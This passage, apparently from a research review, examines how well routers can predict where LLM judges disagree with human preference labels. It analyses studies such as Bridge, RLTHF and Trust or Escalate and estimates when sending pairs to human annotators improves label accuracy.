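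Wedgwood and colleagues take the increase as evidence that verdicts depend on embeddings in a strongly nonlinear way. But the supervised network also had the prompt's embedding and could fit its features to the verdicts, so nonlinearity may not explain the whole increase. They also describe one data split for training the network and another for testing the features, without saying that the two match. If they don't, the network had already trained on many of the test pairs, which would inflate its results.

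Predicting GPT-5.1's verdicts perfectly would only remove the need to run it. GPT-5.1 disagreed with the human label on 30% of the pairs, and its verdict alone doesn't show which pairs those are. The same network could instead be trained to predict disagreements. The dataset contains more than 8,000 disagreements for each judge, but the paper doesn't report training a network on them.

### Bridge: a model of the gap between judges and people

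Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, come closer to the third target with a statistical model called Bridge. It assumes that people's labels depend on an underlying preference score, Zʰ, and that the judge's score, Zˡ, is a distorted version of it:

Zˡ = βZʰ + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Each X is a feature of the pair, such as how much longer the second response is than the first. The scale factor β is the same for every pair. A positive γ means the judge values the feature more than people do, and a negative γ means it values the feature less.

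Nobody can observe Zʰ, so the researchers work backwards:

1. They obtain the probability that the judge gives each verdict, either from the model's output probabilities or by asking it 50 times.
2. They convert these probabilities into the judge's score, Zˡ.
3. They fit a regression that predicts the human labels from Zˡ and the features. Its coefficients yield β and every γ.

The fitted model estimates how likely a person is to prefer each response or call a tie. If the judge picks A and Bridge gives a 55% chance that a person would pick A, the estimated chance of disagreement is 45%. The researchers don't report how well these estimates identify disagreements, so Bridge has no AUROC for the third target.

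They tested six judges, from GPT-4.1 down to small open models, on two datasets. BigGen Bench supplied 2,780 responses that people had rated from 1 to 5, and Chatbot Arena supplied 5,000 comparisons. They started with 47 features of the responses, from word count to a model's rating of creativity, and merged those that overlapped. On Chatbot Arena, three of the remaining 37 features had significant effects, and each of the three was significant for all six judges.

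| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | +0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | +0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | +0.74 |

By these figures, the judges give less weight to length and creativity than the voters do, and more to bold text. Each judge's scores have their own scale, and most judges' coefficients are close to a fixed multiple of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4o-mini's, for example, are all about twice as large. So although GPT-4.1-nano's length coefficient is four times GPT-4.1's, it isn't necessarily four times as biased about length.

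The result for length contradicts the usual view that judges overvalue long answers, and Maia Polo and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4 Turbo, the judge used in AlpacaEval. They argue that studying individual pairs is more reliable than comparing rankings of whole systems, which is what Dubois and colleagues did. But random error in the judge could also produce a negative coefficient. Suppose people's score for a response is its length plus its other merits, and the judge's score is the same plus random errors that vary as much as those merits do. The judge's score then predicts people's preferences imperfectly, and adding length improves the prediction. Bridge would give γ = −1 for length, even though the judge gives length the same weight as people do.

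Bridge has no term for random errors by the judge, and the paper's checks don't cover them. In its controlled tests, GPT-4o-mini simulated both the human annotators and the judge, and the test of a wrongly specified model added a curve to the judge's scores but no noise. Weaker judges probably make more random errors, which would be consistent with the small models' larger coefficients. The features can still help predict human labels, but they are weaker evidence of what the judges are biased against.

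Maia Polo and colleagues plot the gain in fit but don't give figures. Adding the features reduced prediction error on both datasets but noticeably raised accuracy only on Chatbot Arena. Most of the improvement over the raw judge came from the version without features, which only rescales the judge's probabilities to match how often people agree with them. The researchers fitted it with as few as 20 human labels. Rescaling gives a router an estimate of how reliable a confident verdict is, but it does little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones because it leaves the pairs in much the same order of confidence.

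### Signals in order of cost

The cheapest signals are available before the judge sees the pair, and the most expensive require several judge calls:

1. the prompt alone;
2. the prompt and both responses;
3. one judge call, with its verdict and confidence;
4. several calls, to the same judge or to different ones.

The kind of question a prompt asks can, on its own, predict how often a model will disagree with people. In the study of US Supreme Court opinions by Zheng, Lee and colleagues, models agreed with annotators most (75% to 79%) on the same five questions where annotators agreed most with one another (76% to 81%). The two questions with the lowest agreement among annotators (51% and 53%) were among the three with the lowest model–human agreement. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model can't match every annotator when they contradict one another.

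Maia Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the Chatbot Arena prompts into technical and non-technical, and found no significant gaps between judges and people on the technical prompts. They caution that the smaller sample made gaps harder to detect. The same problem appears in the non-technical prompts, where length was no longer significant for three of the six judges even though its coefficients for them were larger than in the full sample.

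Wedgwood and colleagues report the largest difference between subjects. GPT-5.1 agreed with people on about 70% of general pairs, but on only about 30% of pairs of Reddit comments about academia and law. If that is right, the subject alone is a strong predictor of disagreement. However, random guessing would give about 50% agreement, and reversing every verdict on the Reddit pairs would give about 70%, so someone should first check whether the Reddit labels were reversed by mistake.

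Reward models, embeddings and Bridge's features all use both responses. A router can compute most of them with little processing, but the published AUROCs are for predicting splits or verdicts. Knowing which models wrote the responses may add little, since Jha found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed about equally often regardless of the gap between those models.

The verdict from a single judge call can help predict a disagreement if the judge has a position bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response in 61% of Wedgwood and colleagues' pairs, while people chose it in 50%. Together with the judge's 68% agreement with people, these rates imply that it disagreed with them on 35% of the pairs where it chose the second response and 27% of those where it chose the first.

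A judge that can express doubt gives a clearer signal of likely disagreement. For most of the ten models in the Supreme Court study, the most common mismatch was answering "hard to say" where an annotator had chosen a side. A router could catch these mismatches by sending every "hard to say" to a person. It would miss the most common mismatch for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which was choosing the opposite side from the annotator.

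Yu and colleagues found that a model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own verdict, barely differed between right and wrong verdicts. On the search passages from 2019, Gemma 3 4B's confidence averaged 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. The gaps for the other three small open models ranged from 0.003 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.028 for Qwen 3 8B. These averages leave out the pairs on which a model contradicted itself after a swap. Grading passages one at a time, Gemma was slightly more confident when it wrongly called a passage relevant (0.989) than when it correctly did so (0.987).

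The average confidences, 0.979 for right verdicts and 0.964 for wrong ones, aren't enough to establish Yu and colleagues' conclusion that confidence is not a useful sign of reliability. If every verdict had exactly its group's average confidence, confidence would separate right from wrong perfectly. More plausibly, both groups contain many verdicts near 1 and some lower ones. If 80% of right verdicts and 65% of wrong ones had a confidence of 0.999 and the rest had 0.9, the averages would be the same, but the AUROC would be about 0.58. The finding concerns small models judging search results, so it is only weak evidence about the confidence of frontier models comparing chatbot responses.

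**A second call** can repeat the comparison with the responses swapped or use a different judge. Neither paper reports an AUROC for this, but their agreement and error rates imply one. The table assumes the router keeps the first verdict and uses the second only to predict whether human annotators would disagree with the first.

| First judge | Warning sign | Wrong verdicts flagged | Right verdicts flagged | AUROC |
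|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash disagrees | 30% | 12% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Its choice changes after a swap | 60% | 22% | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | Its choice changes after a swap | 69% | 24% | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Its choice changes after a swap | 79% | 30% | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Its choice changes after a swap | 85% | 31% | 0.77 |

Swapping the responses exposes most of the small models' errors because position bias causes most of them. It would expose fewer errors in a judge with less position bias. The swap figures also come from pairs with a clear human winner, whereas GPT-5.1's figures come from general preferences, where people often disagree.

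The second judge helps so little because the judges make many of the same mistakes. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with each other on about 83% of pairs and were both wrong on about 21%. When they agreed, they were therefore wrong 26% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5.1 alone. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have fallen to 15%. Some of the shared errors must be pairs on which the single annotator held a minority view, which adding more judges could not reveal.

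A small test with three judges points the same way. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people compared 100 pairs of grammar corrections. Where these people reached a consensus, the judges' label matched it 77.4% of the time if all three judges agreed and 57.9% if they split two to one. The percentages imply 24 of 31 pairs and 11 of 19, so the difference could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that people tend to disagree on the same pairs as the judges. People reached a consensus on 31 of the 50 pairs where the judges were unanimous, but on only 19 of the 50 where they weren't.

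Using disagreement among judges to flag a pair is different from using their majority vote as the label, and majority votes have done poorly. In *LLMAdBench*, the majority vote of eight judges matched the human label on only about half of the pairs, less often than a single small model trained on human preferences. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority vote of three judges matched the expert majority on 69.2% of 100 samples, while GPT-5-Thinking alone matched it on 75.3%, but the sample is too small to show that the vote was worse.

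### Direct tests, new datasets and new judges

Two papers test whether a judge's confidence predicts its agreement with people. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) introduces Simulated Annotators, a method of estimating a judge's confidence without extra human labels, and uses the estimate to decide which judge to trust on each item. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains an estimator to rank verdicts by how likely people are to agree with them. It reports a higher AUROC than earlier methods on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and a set of summaries.

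The 2026 paper also examined what happens when a router accepts only verdicts above a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold should raise agreement with people. On Chatbot Arena, with Llama 3 8B as the judge, it did so for the new estimator but not for the older method, Simulated Annotators. Raising the threshold on a router that used Simulated Annotators there could have made its labels worse.

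A predictor may also fail on data unlike the data it was fitted to. Bridge's results suggest that the gaps between judges and people vary more by dataset than by judge. Of the three features that mattered for all six judges on Chatbot Arena, only length was significant on BigGen Bench. There, all six judges also undervalued a positive tone, and several overvalued code blocks. The datasets differ in their tasks and in whether people rated or compared responses, and either difference could explain the change.

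Finding the relevant features also takes many labels. When Maia Polo and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena analysis on half of the data, they recovered 46% of the effects that were significant in the full set, and 39% of the effects that were significant in the half were not significant in the full set. A developer with a few hundred labels for a new task could rescale a judge's confidence but would probably miss most of the features behind its errors.

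Even rescaling a judge's confidence on one task may not make it reliable on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether such a correction transfers between tasks, and notes that the earlier studies of judges' confidence it reviews hadn't tested this. If the correction fails, a router whose threshold was set for 90% agreement above it could get much less on the new task, and only new human labels would reveal the drop.

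## What a router gains by sending pairs to people

A router is useful when a developer can afford human labels for only some of the pairs. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, describe the usual arrangement, for which they cite Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences*: the developer trains on a mixture of human and AI labels. A typical router works as follows:

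1. The judge labels every pair.
2. The router scores each pair by how likely the judge's label is to differ from the human reference.
3. People label the highest-scoring pairs until the budget runs out.
4. The human labels replace the judge's labels on those pairs.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, a judge that disagrees with the human reference on 3,000 of them, and a budget of 2,000 human labels. For the table, also assume that the router's scores for disagreements and agreements follow normal distributions with equal variance and, for now, that a human label always matches the reference.

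| How the router chooses | Disagreements caught | Agreement afterwards | Human labels needed to match this at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 600 | 76% | 2,000 |
| AUROC 0.60 | about 820 | 78% | about 2,730 |
| AUROC 0.85 | about 1,500 | 85% | about 5,000 |
| Perfectly | 2,000 | 90% | about 6,670 |

The best model at predicting split pairs in MultiPref had an AUROC close to 0.60. Here, a router with an AUROC of 0.60 adds about two percentage points of agreement over choosing at random which pairs to send to people.

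The table leaves out the labels needed to train the router. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which studies content moderation, lists this need as a limitation because its router learns from examples with known correct decisions. If the developer spends 1,000 of the 2,000 labels on a random training sample, those labels catch 300 disagreements, and the router can direct only the other 1,000. The total number of disagreements caught falls to about 740 with an AUROC of 0.60 and about 1,140 with 0.85. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) needs no extra labels for training because its e-commerce setting requires a labelled set before launch anyway. The paper cautions that its comparison doesn't show that routing is worthwhile when every label is a new expense.

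A learned router also depends on four assumptions:

- **Disagreements are concentrated.** If every pair had the same 30% chance of being a disagreement, no router could expect to catch more than 600.
- **Features of the pair reveal them.** The judge may fail on a recognisable group of pairs, such as Chinese advertisements, or on pairs that look like any others.
- **The pattern is stable.** A router fitted to one dataset and judge has to work on the next, which Bridge's differing results on two datasets make doubtful.
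- **A human label corrects them.** Two experts on the same MultiPref pair disagreed half the time, so the label depends heavily on who gives it. Jha suspects that the choice of annotator pool affects routing too, but tested only its effect on judges and rankings.

### When a human label helps

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A, and the majority view counts as correct. If the judge picks A, sending the pair to a single annotator lowers the label's expected accuracy from 100% to 60%, because an annotator will contradict the majority 40% of the time. If the judge picks B, sending the pair to an annotator raises the expected accuracy from zero to 60%.

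The router doesn't know which case it faces. If the judge's label is right with probability a and a person's with probability h, the expected gain in accuracy is h − a. A developer should send a pair to a person when

(h − a) × v > c

where v is the value of having a right label instead of a wrong one, and c is the extra cost of the human label. If a right label is worth $5 more than a wrong one and a human label costs an extra $1, the expected gain must exceed 20 percentage points. On a pair that people split 95/5, that means sending it when the judge is less than 75% likely to be right. On a 60/40 pair, the judge must be less than 40% likely to be right. With a fixed budget, the developer should start with the pairs that offer the largest expected gain and stop when the gain no longer covers the cost, even if some of the budget is left.

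A router that only predicts disagreement can send the wrong pair to a person. On the 60/40 pair, the judge sides with the majority but still has a 40% chance of disagreeing with a single annotator. On a 95/5 pair where the judge has a 30% chance of picking the wrong side, the chance of disagreement is only 32%. The router would therefore send the 60/40 pair first, even though sending it lowers expected accuracy by 40 points and sending the 95/5 pair raises it by 25.

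Writing about medical AI in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) pointed out that deciding which cases to automate requires estimating both the algorithm's error and the human's error on each case. Most of the routers below estimate only the algorithm's error.

The next table repeats the budget example with annotators who sometimes make mistakes. It shows how many wrong labels 2,000 human labels correct, minus the number of correct labels they replace with wrong ones.

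| Chance that a human label is right | Random choice | AUROC 0.60 | AUROC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +600 | +820 | +1,500 |
| 90% | +400 | +620 | +1,300 |
| 80% | +200 | +420 | +1,100 |
| 70% | 0 | +220 | +900 |

In the last row, people are right as often as the judge, so sending them random pairs gains nothing. The table uses the same human accuracy for every pair, which probably overstates the routers' gains. If the judge's mistakes are mostly on close calls, people will be least reliable on the pairs that the router sends them. On a 60/40 pair, taking the majority answer of three people triples the cost but raises accuracy only from 60% to 65%.

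### RLTHF: large gains with simulated annotators

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report very large gains over random selection. They used HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 training pairs of chatbot responses, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 training pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o labelled the pairs first. The researchers then worked on a random quarter of each dataset:

1. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels.
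2. For each pair, they subtracted the score of the response GPT-4o had rejected from the score of the one it had chosen. A small or negative gap suggests that the label doesn't fit the pattern of GPT-4o's other labels.
3. They reversed the labels with the most negative gaps automatically and used human labels for the next lowest.
4. They retrained the reward model, counting each human label four times and leaving out many doubtful AI labels, and then repeated the process.

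Accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, and from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of TL;DR. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR. These ratios imply that random selection raised accuracy by only about one point on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR.

Most of this advantage can't come from the choice of pairs. The researchers also ran the method with parts switched off, starting from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

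| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, without extra weight or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without the extra weight and the filtering, sending suspicious pairs to people was hardly better than using no human labels. The random baseline, which the paper calls a "strawman", only adds randomly chosen human labels to GPT-4o's. A fairer test of the routing would give the random labels the same weight and filtering.

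The annotators were also simulated. The "human" labels came from the datasets, after the researchers had trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They did this because both datasets contain many annotation errors. But the reversed labels probably also include minority views on close calls, where a real annotator's label is least dependable. The experiment treats every human label as correct by definition, so the fourth assumption can't fail.

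The researchers also trained chatbots on the resulting labels and compared their responses with those of a model that had no preference training. On HH-RLHF, the chatbot trained with targeted labels won 58.1% of comparisons. The chatbot trained with random selection won 52.5%, and the one trained with the dataset labels for every pair won 55.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so they don't show which chatbot people would prefer.

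### Ignorance and disagreement

The gain rule favours pairs on which people agree and the judge's uncertainty comes from its own limits. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tried to separate this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty due to disagreement among people. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted how 100 annotators had divided on each of 3,113 sentence pairs from the ChaosNLI dataset. The labels came from real annotators, but their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, not to compare preferences.

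Lail's method counts each prediction as several human labels, about five in this case. Each item also had between zero and ten actual labels. One more label therefore makes up about a sixth of the evidence on an item with none, but only about a sixteenth on an item that already has ten.

Each rule then chose a tenth of the items for more labels. Ranking items by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while ranking by total uncertainty, which is also high when people disagree, removed 8.2. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, almost as much as ranking by estimated ignorance. The judge's predictions seemed about equally trustworthy on every item, so the ignorance ranking depended almost entirely on label counts. Label counts couldn't help in the budget example, where no pair has a human label yet.

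Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, applied the same distinction without involving people. They trained a small reward model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference and sent uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. They measured uncertainty by how far a pair lies from the reward model's training data, reasoning that a stronger judge can help with unfamiliar pairs but can't resolve a real difference in people's preferences.

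| Benchmark | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The reward model alone scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, while DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%. Because DeepSeek-R1 was much better overall on RM-Bench, even sending it randomly chosen pairs helped there. People may not have such a large lead over the AI judge they correct.

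Uncertain pairs also took longer to judge. When the router sent 24% of RewardBench to DeepSeek-R1, the evaluation took 540 seconds, compared with 361 for the same number of random pairs. Even so, uncertainty routing reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. If hard pairs also take people longer, their cost in the gain rule is higher.

A judge can also be confidently wrong, and a router that looks only for low confidence will miss those errors. Ding and colleagues looked for them by comparing the predictions of a small model with those of three larger ones. If the small model gives response A a probability p of being preferred and the larger models give it μ on average, the expected squared error of the small model's label is

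s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

When the small model is undecided (p = 0.5), the score is 0.25 whatever the larger models predict. When the small model gives A a 90% chance and the larger models give A 20%, the score rises to 0.65.

The researchers simulated buying labels for 20% of the comparisons in four collections of synthetic user profiles. They compared how much each method improved label quality with the improvement from an ideal selection made with all the labels visible. With every profile weighted equally, random choice achieved 25% of the ideal improvement, choosing the small model's least certain predictions achieved about 33%, and the new score achieved 56% to 57%. As in *RLTHF*, each purchased label by definition removed all the error on its comparison.

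Ding and colleagues also weighted correct labels by whose preference they record. When they doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the profiles, those profiles received more than a third of the labels. Label quality for those profiles rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but average quality across all profiles fell.

### Selective judging: *Trust or Escalate*

A judge can also leave a pair unlabelled. *Trust or Escalate* prompts a model five times, with a different set of five labelled examples each time, and averages the probabilities it gives to each response. If the higher average falls below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the pair gets no label. The researchers set the thresholds on 500 pairs with human labels, allowing for sampling error, so that agreement with people on the pairs the models label should reach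 a chosen target with at least 90% probability.

With a target of 85% agreement with people, the system labelled 63.2% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and agreed with people on 85.8% of those. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 Turbo with the same kind of prompting agreed with people on 78.5% of all pairs.

The paper does not compare this method with random selection, but these figures make a comparison possible. If people labelled the remaining 36.8% of pairs and always matched the reference, overall agreement would be about 91%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to people and leaving the rest to GPT-4 Turbo would give about 86%.

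Real annotators would improve the results less than perfect human labels would, because people also disagree more on the pairs that the system declines. The researchers collected three to five labels on some pairs. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on declined pairs, compared with 90.2% on the others. If GPT-4 Turbo did as well as the whole system on the pairs that weren't declined, the figures above imply that it matched the single recorded vote on about 66% of declined pairs. A judge would match a single vote that often if it picked the majority's choice on 75% of those pairs. A new annotator would then pick the majority's choice only about 6 points more often than the judge, compared with a gain of 34 points from perfect human labels. This estimate is rough, partly because the 81.5% comes from a run with a 90% target.

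*SCOPE* (2026) also lets users set an acceptable error rate for pairwise verdicts. Its confidence measure is designed to cancel the judge's bias, and the paper reports accepting more verdicts while staying within that error rate.

### A test with 416 real raters

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested routing with real people, but on questions with known answers rather than preference comparisons. They collected 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items, such as factual questions and cases of possible deception or unsafe behaviour by an AI. For each item, they took the most common answer among three raters.

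These groups of raters were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. A router that sent all of these disputed items to the raters and used their answers would score 2.8 points lower than Sonnet alone. A router that always chose the correct side would reach 78.0%.

The researchers tested three confidence-based routing rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the routers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, people or the model, used alone. Choosing between the sources at random would also do worse than the better one, so a router that beats random choice can still do worse than sending every pair to the better source.

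Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the raters corrected only 36.7% of Sonnet's errors and got about 24% of its right answers wrong. At those rates, sending items to people improves the result only if Sonnet got more than 39% of those items wrong, and its error rate across all items was 35%. A signal with an AUROC of 0.73 should easily select items with an error rate above 39%. People therefore probably did worse on the questions where Sonnet was unsure, or the signal mainly separated easy datasets from hard ones, which doesn't help within a dataset.

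Showing raters the AI's suggestions seemed to make their labels less useful for routing. When raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, they corrected 20.6% of its errors, down from 36.7%. Their overall accuracy barely changed, because they also accepted more of its right answers. The study didn't establish that the suggestions caused the change, but MT-Bench labellers were also often willing to change their choice after reading GPT-4's argument. A developer who wants independent corrections should hide the judge's verdict from annotators.

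### New datasets and new judges

Few of these experiments test whether a router still works when the data or the judge changes.

| Study | Labels used for the routed items | What was new at test time |
|---|---|---|
| *RLTHF* | Dataset labels, some reversed by a reward model | Nothing for the router, which the researchers refitted to each dataset and judge |
| Ding and colleagues | Labels from synthetic profiles | Nothing to transfer, since the router learned from no human labels |
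| Lail | Real labels, from 100 annotators per item | New labels for the same items |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues | Verdicts from DeepSeek-R1 | Two datasets |
| *Trust or Escalate* | None, but real labels to set thresholds and check agreement | Chatbots whose responses were not in the calibration set |
| Shi and colleagues | Real labels, three raters per item | Two datasets |

The routing signal in Xu, Lu and colleagues' study beat random choice on both new datasets, which is the best evidence here that a router can transfer. However, the signal measures how unfamiliar a pair is to a reward model, and the router sends pairs to another model, so the study doesn't show that people would correct the errors. When tested with new chatbots, the method in *Trust or Escalate* met its agreement guarantee more than 90% of the time, while labelling slightly fewer pairs, but the prompts still came from Chatbot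 Arena and the judges stayed the same.

Shi and colleagues come closest to a full test, using real people and two datasets that supplied no training items. But on average they found no gain that could transfer, and they fitted a separate rule for each AI model. None of the six studies fitted a router to one judge's errors and then used it on another judge, so developers who replace a judge can't assume that the old router will find the new judge's mistakes.

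They could check by using 200 of the human labels on randomly chosen pairs. In the budget example, the AI judge and the human would disagree on about 60 of these, enough to estimate the router's AUROC to within about 0.09. That is precise enough to tell 0.85 from 0.60, but only just enough to tell 0.60 from guessing, which scores 0.50. To find out whether human labels improve accuracy, they would also need labels from several other people on the same pairs.
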